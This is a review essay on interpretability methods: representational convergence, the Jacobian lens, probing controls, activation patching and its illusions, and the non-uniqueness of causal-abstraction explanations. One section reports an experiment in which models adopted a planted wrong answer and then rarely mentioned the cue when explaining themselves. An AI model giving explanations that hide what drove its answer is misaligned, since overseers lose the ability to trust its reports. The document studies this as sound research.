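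He states these as separate claims, and the claim about learning systems could be true even if the claim about people is false. Networks might all learn the same summaries while people use different ones. Most of the evidence so far compares networks with one another.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and a network trained on either should come to represent the world that produced both. The researchers expect this convergence because few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them,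 and training favors simple solutions.

They can prove convergence for an idealized world, in which every picture or caption identifies exactly one event. Certain networks that learn which observations occur close together will then end up with hidden states f(a) and f(b) for which

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

Here P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b together, and c is a constant. Suppose a and b each make up 10 percent of observations, so chance alone would pair them 1 percent of the time. If they occur together 4 percent of the time, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.39. This number is the same whether a and b are photographs or captions of the same events, so a vision network and a language network would learn the same similarities.

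The proof doesn't cover captions that leave things out, as real ones do, or sentences that no picture conveys, such as Huh and colleagues' example, "I believe in the freedom of speech." *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations align, but objects that they can't converge to the underlying reality in this account, because that reality is not itself a representation.

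Hidden states from different networks have different coordinates and often different lengths, so researchers testing the hypothesis on real networks usually compare which items each network represents as similar. For a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption, they find the ten photographs with the most similar hidden states in the vision network and the ten captions with the most similar hidden states in the language network. If three of those captions belong to photographs in the first group, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the average over all items, so 1 means complete agreement. With 1,024 items, unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

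Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on a range of tasks resembled one another more than weak ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models, although the two kinds had learned from different data. But the agreement reached only 0.16, and the researchers leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

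Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found a more practical sign of shared structure. They trained a program to translate one model's text vectors into another's, without using any pairs of vectors known to come from the same text. They trained it to produce vectors that statistically resembled the second model's, to preserve distances, and to recover the original when translating back. For the best pairs of models, the cosine similarity between the translated vector and the second model's own vector for the same text reached 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. This would hardly be possible if the two sets of vectors had different shapes. However, the strongest results were between models trained on text, probably much of it the same.

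### What survives better measurement

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can look similar because of how researchers measure similarity. Some measures give unrelated networks a positive score when their hidden states have many entries and the researchers test few items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deep networks an advantage because they have more layers to try.

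To correct for both effects, they shuffled the items so that images no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the best match many times. They then found the score τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5 percent of the time, and replaced the original score s by

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or by zero if s was below τ. A score of 0.30 with τ at 0.20 becomes 0.125. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, they looked at how strongly similarity tracked the language model's ability. For a measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbor score it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on who is near whom, but not on the overall arrangement or even on how near the neighbors are.

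Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, think even this claim is too strong. With only 1,024 items to choose from, two networks may pick the same neighbor because nothing closer is available. Given millions of items, a vision model might match a photo of a car with a photo of another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the first photo's caption with a caption about the same model of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the score for ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

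Agreeing on the closest ten is much harder among 15 million items than among 1,024, so some drop in scores was to be expected. But pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the closest 1 percent of each collection, agreement between images and text stayed steady. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

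Longer captions improved agreement between language and vision models, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, so missing information may not be the only cause of the disagreement. Even with 500-word captions, the agreement between language and vision models on the overall ordering of similarities was only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between two vision models. Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77 to 85 percent, so the models partly agree on details too. The trend that Huh and colleagues reported has also weakened, because recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests no longer agree more with vision models.

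*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation from Gröger and colleagues for why the overall arrangement fails to match. It connects all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of links, then counts the links the two networks share. This tests the overall arrangement without comparing distances. Capable models share more of these links, even after the correction for chance. The overlap is much smaller when the links must also have similar lengths. On this account, convergence disappeared because distances had to be equal, and scale had little to do with it.

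These results are fairly consistent with each other. Different networks group things in somewhat similar ways, but the distances they place between those things match much less. The shared grouping is probably enough to support an explanation that a model is treating an input as a dog, but an explanation that depends on a fine distinction, such as the one between an insult and a joke among friends, needs its own evidence.

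Similarity scores also have a limit that better statistics won't remove. Suppose a network's hidden state is the same for horses and for cows seen in fog. It could represent "horse", with foggy cows as mistakes, or "horse or foggy cow". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariation cannot solve it. Two networks that both group foggy cows with horses would match perfectly, but a person who called their shared concept "horse" would still mispredict how both respond to foggy cows.

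### Comparing models with people

The Platonic hypothesis therefore implies something about people only if people share the networks' representation. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states this extra assumption and proposes to test it by checking whether the factors that should push models toward a common representation also make them more like human brains. AlphaZero's chess concepts passed more clearly to other networks than to grandmasters, which is a reason not to take the assumption for granted. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to make models imitate human abilities, so models may come to resemble people even if other forms of intelligence are possible.

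In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared people with an image classifier using an odd-one-out task. A person sees three objects and picks the one that least belongs, leaving the two that seem most alike. People made 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 everyday objects, and the researchers calculated the classifier's choices from its hidden states. They then looked for a short list of dimensions that would account for each set of choices, and found about 70 for each.

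Many of the classifier's dimensions looked easy to name, but they differed substantially from the human ones. People grouped objects mainly by meaning, for example by whether something is food or a tool, while the classifier relied much more on visual properties such as color, shape and texture. The classifier could therefore agree with a person that two objects belong together, but for a different reason.

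In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of task to ChatGPT-3.5 and to a Google model that also processes images. They report that 4.7 million of the models' choices yielded 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret, and that objects clustered much as they do for people. This is more encouraging than the result for the classifier. But the dimensions come from the models' answers, and models trained on what people write about objects may have learned to answer as people would. Haiku's story about carrying the 1 is a reason not to infer the underlying computation from such answers.

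In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) compared vectors inside language models with data from classic experiments on human categories. In those experiments, people rated how typical items were of their categories, with 1,049 items across 34 categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. Clusters of the models' vectors matched the human categories well above chance. Within a category, though, an item's closeness to the category name was only weakly related to how typical people found it. The models' clusters also summarized the items more compactly than the human categories, which kept distinctions that a summary aimed only at compactness would drop.

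As with vision and language models, the broad categories match better than the details. All three studies used familiar things with everyday names, so they can show that a model handles a human concept differently, but they could not have discovered a concept that people lack. To find one, researchers have to start from the model's hidden states and ask how much of them human words account for.

### The Jacobian lens

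*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, does this with the word-linked directions described in the first section. The tool that finds them is called the Jacobian lens. Imagine nudging one entry of the hidden state h at layer ℓ and recording how much each entry of the final state changes, for the current token and every later one. A table of these rates of change for all the entries is a Jacobian matrix. The lens uses its average,

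J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over token positions t, later or equal positions t′, and a thousand prompts. In a single prompt about legs, a pattern for "spider" may mainly make "8" more likely. Averaging over many unrelated prompts removes most such side effects and leaves the general tendency to say "spider".

To read a state h, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual final steps, which rescale the result and multiply it by the matrix W that converts states into word scores:

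lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

The softmax turns scores into probabilities. Each row of W J_ℓ is a direction tied to one token. The vocabulary has more tokens than the state has entries, so adding enough of these directions could produce practically any state, and describing a state as such a sum would be uninformative. The researchers therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually at most 25, and only in positive amounts. They call the set of states that can be built this way the J-space. The directions resemble the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, except that each has a token attached from the start.

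Researchers can also use the same directions to change a state. Suppose that in a toy model the direction for "spider" is (1, 0) and the direction for "ant" is (0, 1). The state (3, 1) then contains 3 units of spider and 1 of ant, and swapping the amounts gives (1, 3). A real state has thousands of other directions, and the swap doesn't change the amounts along those.

### A small part with a large effect

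After subtracting what random directions would explain, the J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues also computed vectors for many concepts. For each concept, they recorded the hidden state after "Tell me about" and the concept's name, then subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a sum of 16 word directions and a remainder. The sum made up a median of 6 to 7 percent of the vector.

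In the main test, the researchers asked Claude to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the pattern for its choice with the pattern for another item, and counted how often the new item reached the model's top five outputs. In a second test, they used questions with an unstated middle step, like the one about the legs of the animal that spins webs. They obtained the vectors from prompts that implied the middle step in various ways, and counted how often the answer changed to fit the new concept.

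| What the researchers exchanged | New item in top five | Answer to two-step question changed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain word directions | 88% | 60% |
| Word-linked part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word-linked part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The bottom row suggests the remainder works mostly by making later layers put the concept back into word-linked form. When the researchers prevented this, the remainder had almost no effect.

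The 59 percent needs some qualification because the researchers scaled all changes in that test to the same size. The word-linked part has only 6 or 7 percent of a vector's variance, which is about a quarter of its length, so scaling made it almost four times stronger relative to the remainder than it naturally is. The researchers also chose the word directions for their effect on words, so it isn't surprising that these directions control which word the model outputs.

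The two-step questions are better evidence, because the exchanged word is not the answer. Exchanging the middle step, such as "spider", took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than exchanging the answer, such as "8". If the first exchange worked only because the direction for "spider" included a little of the direction for "8", both should have taken effect at the same depth. So the model seems to use the middle step to find the answer.

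A concept also has to work in more than one question. The researchers swapped the model's word direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. So a word direction can function much as the word's meaning does for a person, but in many cases it doesn't.

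### What the other nine-tenths might be

Variance doesn't measure knowledge, so this result doesn't show that over 90 percent of a model's knowledge is foreign to people. Suppose one entry of a state is either 10 or −10, another is either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The second entry has less than 1 percent of the total variance, but each entry encodes the answer to exactly one yes-or-no question. A later layer can multiply the second entry by 10, which makes it as large as the first.

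Some of the remainder also concerns things that people understand, such as the length of a line. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue a text with lines of roughly equal length. It broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no number words appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and Claude answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks, so the model evidently held the length in a form with no word attached.

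Anthropic reports a similar result for language identity. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude named Victor Hugo as an author in the passage's language but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers also found that features outside the J-space were mostly low-level ones for syntax and bookkeeping. Linguists have names for many of these. A pattern can therefore lie outside the J-space because the model uses it automatically, so being outside it is not evidence that people lack the concept.

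Another part of the remainder may simply take more than one token to name. The lens covers only single tokens, so it shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues extended it to about 12,700 common words, using the average hidden state just before each word would naturally appear. They used the extension to replace the representation of Tchaikovsky with that of Beethoven, and Claude then said the composer of *Swan Lake* was German.

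They also trained a model to propose short phrases for a state. On Claude Haiku 4.5, combinations of these phrases accounted for 31 percent of the variance, after a rescaling that keeps a few large directions from dominating. That figure can't be compared directly with the 10 percent, but it suggests that longer descriptions can account for more of the state. The researchers expect that their lens misses part of the structure they are looking for. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in later layers some of its top words make no sense to them. Even a sensible list of words leaves out how the concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several thoughts.

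A word on the list also doesn't guarantee that the model uses it the way the reader does. The lens identifies a direction by the word that direction promotes, and a model can use a word very differently from people, as Gemma did when it treated "lack" as a request for brevity. Questions about harvestmen might reveal a difference that questions about ordinary spiders wouldn't, because harvestmen look like spiders and have eight legs but belong to another group. Researchers could collect many such borderline cases, have people sort them, and check whether the model's "spider" direction responds to the same ones and changes the model's answers accordingly.

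For the remainder, researchers would have to look for patterns that affect the model's behavior, allow increasingly long descriptions of them, and test how well people who had studied a description could predict that behavior. If the predictions kept improving as the descriptions grew, the missing concepts would be ones that people have or can learn. If the improvement stopped, researchers could train a second network on the same examples, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's students, to see whether there was anything left to learn.

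## Does decoding a concept show that the model uses it?

A pattern that people can name explains a model's behavior only if the model uses it. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, (a, b), where b is 1 when the input sentence is in the past tense and −1 otherwise, and the output is 2a. A probe that reads b will recognize the past tense perfectly. But the states (3, 1) and (3, −1) both give an output of 6, because the model doesn't use the tense information in b to compute the output.

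Real networks can easily contain such leftovers, because training doesn't penalize a state for including information that later layers ignore. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several fields use the word "representation", distinguishes information that a system could use from information that it does use. It gives the example of networks whose hidden states keep properties such as shape and color apart. In tests, this separation evidently wasn't enough for such networks to handle unfamiliar combinations of those properties, although it ought to help.

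### Control tasks

A successful probe may not even show that the hidden state encodes the concept, because the probe could have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave the first systematic warning about this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. A hidden state usually reveals which word it belongs to, so a flexible probe can memorize that "dog" is a noun without using any grammatical information in the state.

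To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar is no help with this control task, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its label. They defined selectivity as

accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
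|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real labels, but the one with 1,000 units is nearly as accurate when it has to memorize meaningless labels. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognize.

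*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because they give each word only one label, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English. It argues that the best solution to a control task is therefore pure memorization, and that the task is a poor comparison for real grammar. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74.48 percent on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a hidden state can't contain anything useful for a random task.

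Researchers still use the idea, adapting it to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To test for this, the researchers also trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The probes trained on the real labels did better in all 50 cases, with an average difference in AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

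A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats high selectivity as evidence that a state genuinely encodes the property. That is reasonable, but the entry b would also pass such a test, so passing it doesn't show that the model uses the property. Finding that out requires changing the state.

### Harding's three criteria

Ayonrinde and Jaburi took their three conditions for a representation (information, use and possible misrepresentation) from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), which gives a test for each. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model from Google, has learned to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical but wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room," and that a researcher suspects BERT misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb.

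A probe can test for information, because its average error on new sentences limits how little the states contain about parts of speech:

information ≥ uncertainty about the label − the probe's average loss

If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. If a probe predicts the label from the states with an average loss of 0.2 bits, the states contain at least 0.8 bits of information about the label.

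To test for use, the researcher removes only the information about parts of speech from the state and checks whether BERT gets worse at judging grammar. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher changes the state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should become more likely to accept the sentence.

It is difficult to remove one property without disturbing others. In Harding's example, BERT has to choose between "waves" and "wave" in a sentence about a man with some children waving at us. If a researcher removes the information about singular and plural, and BERT then assigns the two forms equal probability, it seems to have been using that information. But the removal might also have scrambled the sentence's structure, so that BERT could no longer identify "man" as the subject. Harding therefore requires probes for other properties to give nearly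 the same results before and after the removal. Researchers can't check every property, so the evidence is a matter of degree.

Another difficulty is that later layers may not extract the property the way the researcher's probe does. Harding wants the removal to work against every probe that could plausibly approximate how the later layers extract it, which in practice means training several probes.

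*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets similar conditions for information and use, but argues that misrepresentation doesn't belong in the definition, because representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. It also argues that tying a representation to one task makes the result less general. The third test is useful even if it isn't part of the definition, because an explanation that must account for a model's mistakes can be shown wrong in more ways.

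### Removing a concept, or patching one in

To remove a concept, a researcher trains a linear probe and takes the direction d that it reads, scaled to length 1. The researcher then subtracts the part of the state that lies along d:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

For example, let h = (3, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8). The amount along d is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so h′ = (3, 1) − (1.56, 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08). This state has nothing left along d, and the researcher runs the remaining layers on it.

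A second probe may still find the concept along another direction. Researchers can train a new probe on the altered states, remove its direction too, and repeat until new probes do no better than guessing. By then they may have removed so much that the model would do worse even if the directions had nothing to do with the concept. As Harding recounts, Elazar and colleagues therefore compared their results with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Even if performance doesn't fall, the model may have been using the concept, because a backup mechanism can take over in later layers.

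Patching replaces a concept's value instead of deleting it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes sentences about where landmarks are. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's output, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved output in place of the component's own. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

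Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that this kind of intervention uses only values that real inputs produce, which makes it less likely to push the network into a condition it never normally reaches. But a whole state carries many concepts at once. To isolate one, researchers often patch along a single direction v of length 1:

patched state = h + ((h_source − h) · v) v

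In the network that outputs 2a, take h = (3, 1) and a source state of (5, −1). Patching along (0, 1) gives (3, −1), and the output is still 6. Patching along (1, 0) gives (5, 1), and the output rises to 10. Here, the patching results correctly show that the network uses a and ignores b.

### The subspace illusion

Patching along one direction can also make a model use information that it doesn't otherwise use. Suppose a later layer reads only the second entry of a state, which is 0 for every ordinary input. If one input has the state (1, 0) and another has (−1, 0), the later layer produces the same output for both.

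We can now patch the first state from the second along v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the states is (−2, 0), and its component along v is −√2. Multiplying this by v gives (−1, −1), so the patched state is (0, −1). The later layer receives −1 where it always received 0, and the output changes. This change comes through a path the model never used, but a researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that v carries whatever distinguishes the two inputs. Copying the whole state would have given (−1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

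Makelov and colleagues call the first entry disconnected, because changing it has no effect, and the second dormant, because it could have an effect but doesn't vary. Values along the direction v vary because of the disconnected entry, and changing them has an effect because of the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store, then has to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP at layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used training to find the direction in that MLP that, when patched, best switched the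 model's answer to the wrong name. They then did the same for the residual stream, which does carry the signal.

The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100 percent, the model is undecided on average, and above that it prefers the wrong name.

| What the researchers patched | MLP at layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 124% |
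| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP, copying all the activations slightly helped the model choose correctly, but copying them along only one direction reduced its preference for the correct choice by nearly half. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained after the same change.

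The conditions for this illusion are common. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output entries, so at least three quarters of the independent directions among its neurons are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues expect a similar direction in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. They also think the illusion explains why changing a single weight matrix can make a model state a new fact even when the old fact doesn't seem to be stored there. If they're right, a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

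### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the evidence from real models was weak. Some of them had developed distributed alignment search, the method that finds such directions by training. The MLP direction shifted the model's preference but changed its choice in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Their own direction in the residual stream changed the choice in 70 percent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift still matters because several components can contribute to one choice. Wu and colleagues also criticized an experiment on facts that fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, because many directions could produce one known answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

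Their main technical objection is that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad. They use a network from the original paper that turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so its output is always x. Everyone agrees that the third entry carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of that entry's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched along this remainder from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output rose only to 1.8 instead of 5.

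This calculation leaves the remainder at less than half its original length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did, raises the output to exactly 5, so the good direction passes, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection. But the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes too, because this output depends on only one direction and every remainder points along it. The example therefore shows that the test is useless when the next step depends on only one direction, not that the test rejects good directions.

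Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because they see these effects as ordinary facts about information spread over many neurons. Makelov and colleagues concede that the arithmetic of the three-entry network doesn't determine whether the third entry or the illusory direction is the real path, since rotating the coordinates can put the illusory direction in the third entry's place. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

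Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of patching along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the two-entry example, patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the second entry by −1, and patching along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by +1. These changes sum to 0, which is also the effect of copying the whole state. So patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if patching the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. Training that rewards larger effects will tend to find such a part.

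The researchers compared patching a learned direction with patching the whole state at 18,221 places in six small models, where a place is one part of a sentence at one layer. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one example, a model was judging a movie review, and the researchers patched its state at the review's verb using a review with the opposite opinion. Copying the whole state moved the model's answer 9 percent as far as changing the review itself did, while copying only the part along the learned direction moved it 86 percent as far.

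The training goal accounts for most of this. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. At that state, directions trained to produce larger effects typically produced 1.6 to 3 times that effect, while directions trained to match it came within about 3 percent.

A researcher can therefore check a learned direction by copying the whole state at the same place. This check could miss a concept if another concept in the state canceled its effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the network passes on only the net effect, but a researcher may still want to know about both concepts. The best remedy is to use pairs of inputs that differ in only one concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz used sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and learned directions still overshot in all 84 cases at the last state. A second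 concept therefore probably didn't cause the overshoot.

### Does a self-explanation use the state behind the answer?

Similar problems arise when a model explains its own answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asks what evidence would show that the model based its explanation on the computation that produced the answer, rather than making up a plausible story from the answer alone.

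In the experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions after reading "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points from about 22 percent. When asked afterward to explain their choices, three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the cue at most 1.8 percent of the time, and the fourth did so 6.4 percent.

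A model that doesn't mention the cue may still have used its representation of the cue to write the explanation, so the text alone can't settle the question. Eftekharizadeh considers three kinds of internal evidence and gives each a control that removes the cue's identity:

- A few components may account for most of the effect. The control uses other components of the same kind and layer that matter about as much to the model in general.
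- Copying states from the answering run into the explaining run may change the explanation. The control copies states from a run with a different cue, or from neutral text of the same length.
- A direction may predict which option the cue named, and changing the state along it may affect the explanation. The control fits a direction in the same way after scrambling the cue labels.

In the three main models, none of the evidence passed its control. One direction predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect, and changing the state along it had the largest effect in the study. A random direction with matching geometry had a smaller effect in all three repetitions. But directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, even though they couldn't identify the cue. The remaining effect wasn't enough to establish that the explanation depended on which option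 the cue had named.

The fourth model passed one test, but either of two problems could have produced the result. The real direction and its control changed the state by different amounts, and changing the cue also changed whether the cue agreed with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh reports both problems instead of making the test stricter afterwards.

A failed test leaves open whether the explanation depends on the cue, which might act through another layer, another direction or a nonlinear code. The test also measures small changes in the probability of the next token, which may not change the written explanation. Models trained to describe another model's hidden states can also produce a plausible story without using the relevant part of the state.

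### What would settle a claim of use

The evidence that GPT-2 uses its signal for which name came first is close to conclusive. Copying the whole residual stream reverses the model's preference, so the signal passes through it. Makelov and colleagues also found the signal without training a direction for its effect on the output, by calculating which change to the residual stream would most shift the later attention heads from one name to the other. Patching along that direction removed 112 percent of the preference for the right name, which is within the 124 percent removed by patching the whole residual stream. Patching along the direction found by training removed 141 percent, which is more than the network itself passes on.

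To make a similar case for self-explanations, researchers would choose a layer and a direction before seeing which interventions work, then test them on new questions. Changing the state along that direction to represent a different cue should change the explanation in the way expected from the new cue, and by no more than copying the whole state does. Directions fitted to scrambled labels should have much less effect when they change the state by the same amount. Some tests should also change the cue without changing whether it agrees with the answer.

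A simpler experiment could provide evidence against use by changing the cue in the prompt while keeping the model's answer fixed. If this change left the probabilities of the words in the explanation the same across many questions, the cue would have no net effect on those explanations for a hidden state to carry.

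## Does only one explanation fit a given network?

An intervention can show that a model uses one concept. Describing a whole algorithm is a stronger claim, because it specifies several intermediate values and how each depends on the others. Two algorithms can give the same output for every input but use different steps. For example, XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. One algorithm for it calculates "(a or b) and not (a and b)", or "either but not both". Another calculates "(a and not b) or (b and not a)", or "one without the other".

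| Input (a, b) | a or b | not (a and b) | a and not b | b and not a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a value in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always lead to the same output. The usual change is an interchange intervention, which is patching done in both the algorithm and the network. In each, it copies an intermediate value from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base.

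Let the base input be (1, 1) and the source input be (1, 0). In the either-but-not-both algorithm, copying the value of "a or b" changes nothing, because it is 1 for both inputs, so the output stays 0. In the one-without-the-other algorithm, copying the value of "a and not b" replaces a 0 with a 1, so the output becomes 1.

Now suppose that a network computes the hidden state

h = (max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a))

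and answers 1 if the two entries add up to more than 0.5. The base gives (0, 0) and the source gives (1, 0). Copying the first entry from the source turns the base's state into (1, 0), and the network answers 1, as the one-without-the-other algorithm predicts. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after matching changes. Two bits give 16 such pairs, and this network agrees with the one-without-the-other algorithm on all of them. If a researcher took the first entry to mean "a or b", the network would agree with the either-but-not-both algorithm on only 10.

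In larger networks, a value rarely has an entry to itself. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns the hidden state into a new list of equally many numbers. They exchange entries of the new list and then convert it back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen entries taken from φ(h_source))

Distributed alignment search usually restricts the map φ to rotations and learns the rotation with the highest accuracy through training. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one map can work for the same algorithm. It would be more troubling if incompatible algorithms could fit the same network.

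### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR and counted the explanations that fit it. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to test nearly every possible explanation.

They first looked for circuits by running every possible sub-network with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", so that the labels were consistent with one another and with the neurons' activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such labelings each, or about 45,500 in total.

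They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and testing every group of neurons as a possible location for each intermediate value. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique, even under a test that uses interventions.

Their appendix describes another XOR network in more detail and shows how one circuit can have many readings. To read a neuron as a gate, the researchers choose a cutoff and call activity on one side 0 and on the other side 1. For one neuron, a cutoff of −0.003 separates the input (1, 1) from the rest, so the neuron computes "not both". A cutoff of 0.321 separates (0, 0) from the rest, so the same neuron computes "neither". One circuit in this network had 24 complete readings.

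These two readings are more compatible than they look, because the neuron's activity seems to depend on how many inputs are 1, and each cutoff keeps only part of that information. If labels could take three values, one better description could replace both readings. Many of the 45,500 readings may similarly result from requiring every label to be 0 or 1. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because each one correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

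Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The counts of readings are too low because the researchers had to skip the densest circuits and considered only labels for single neurons.

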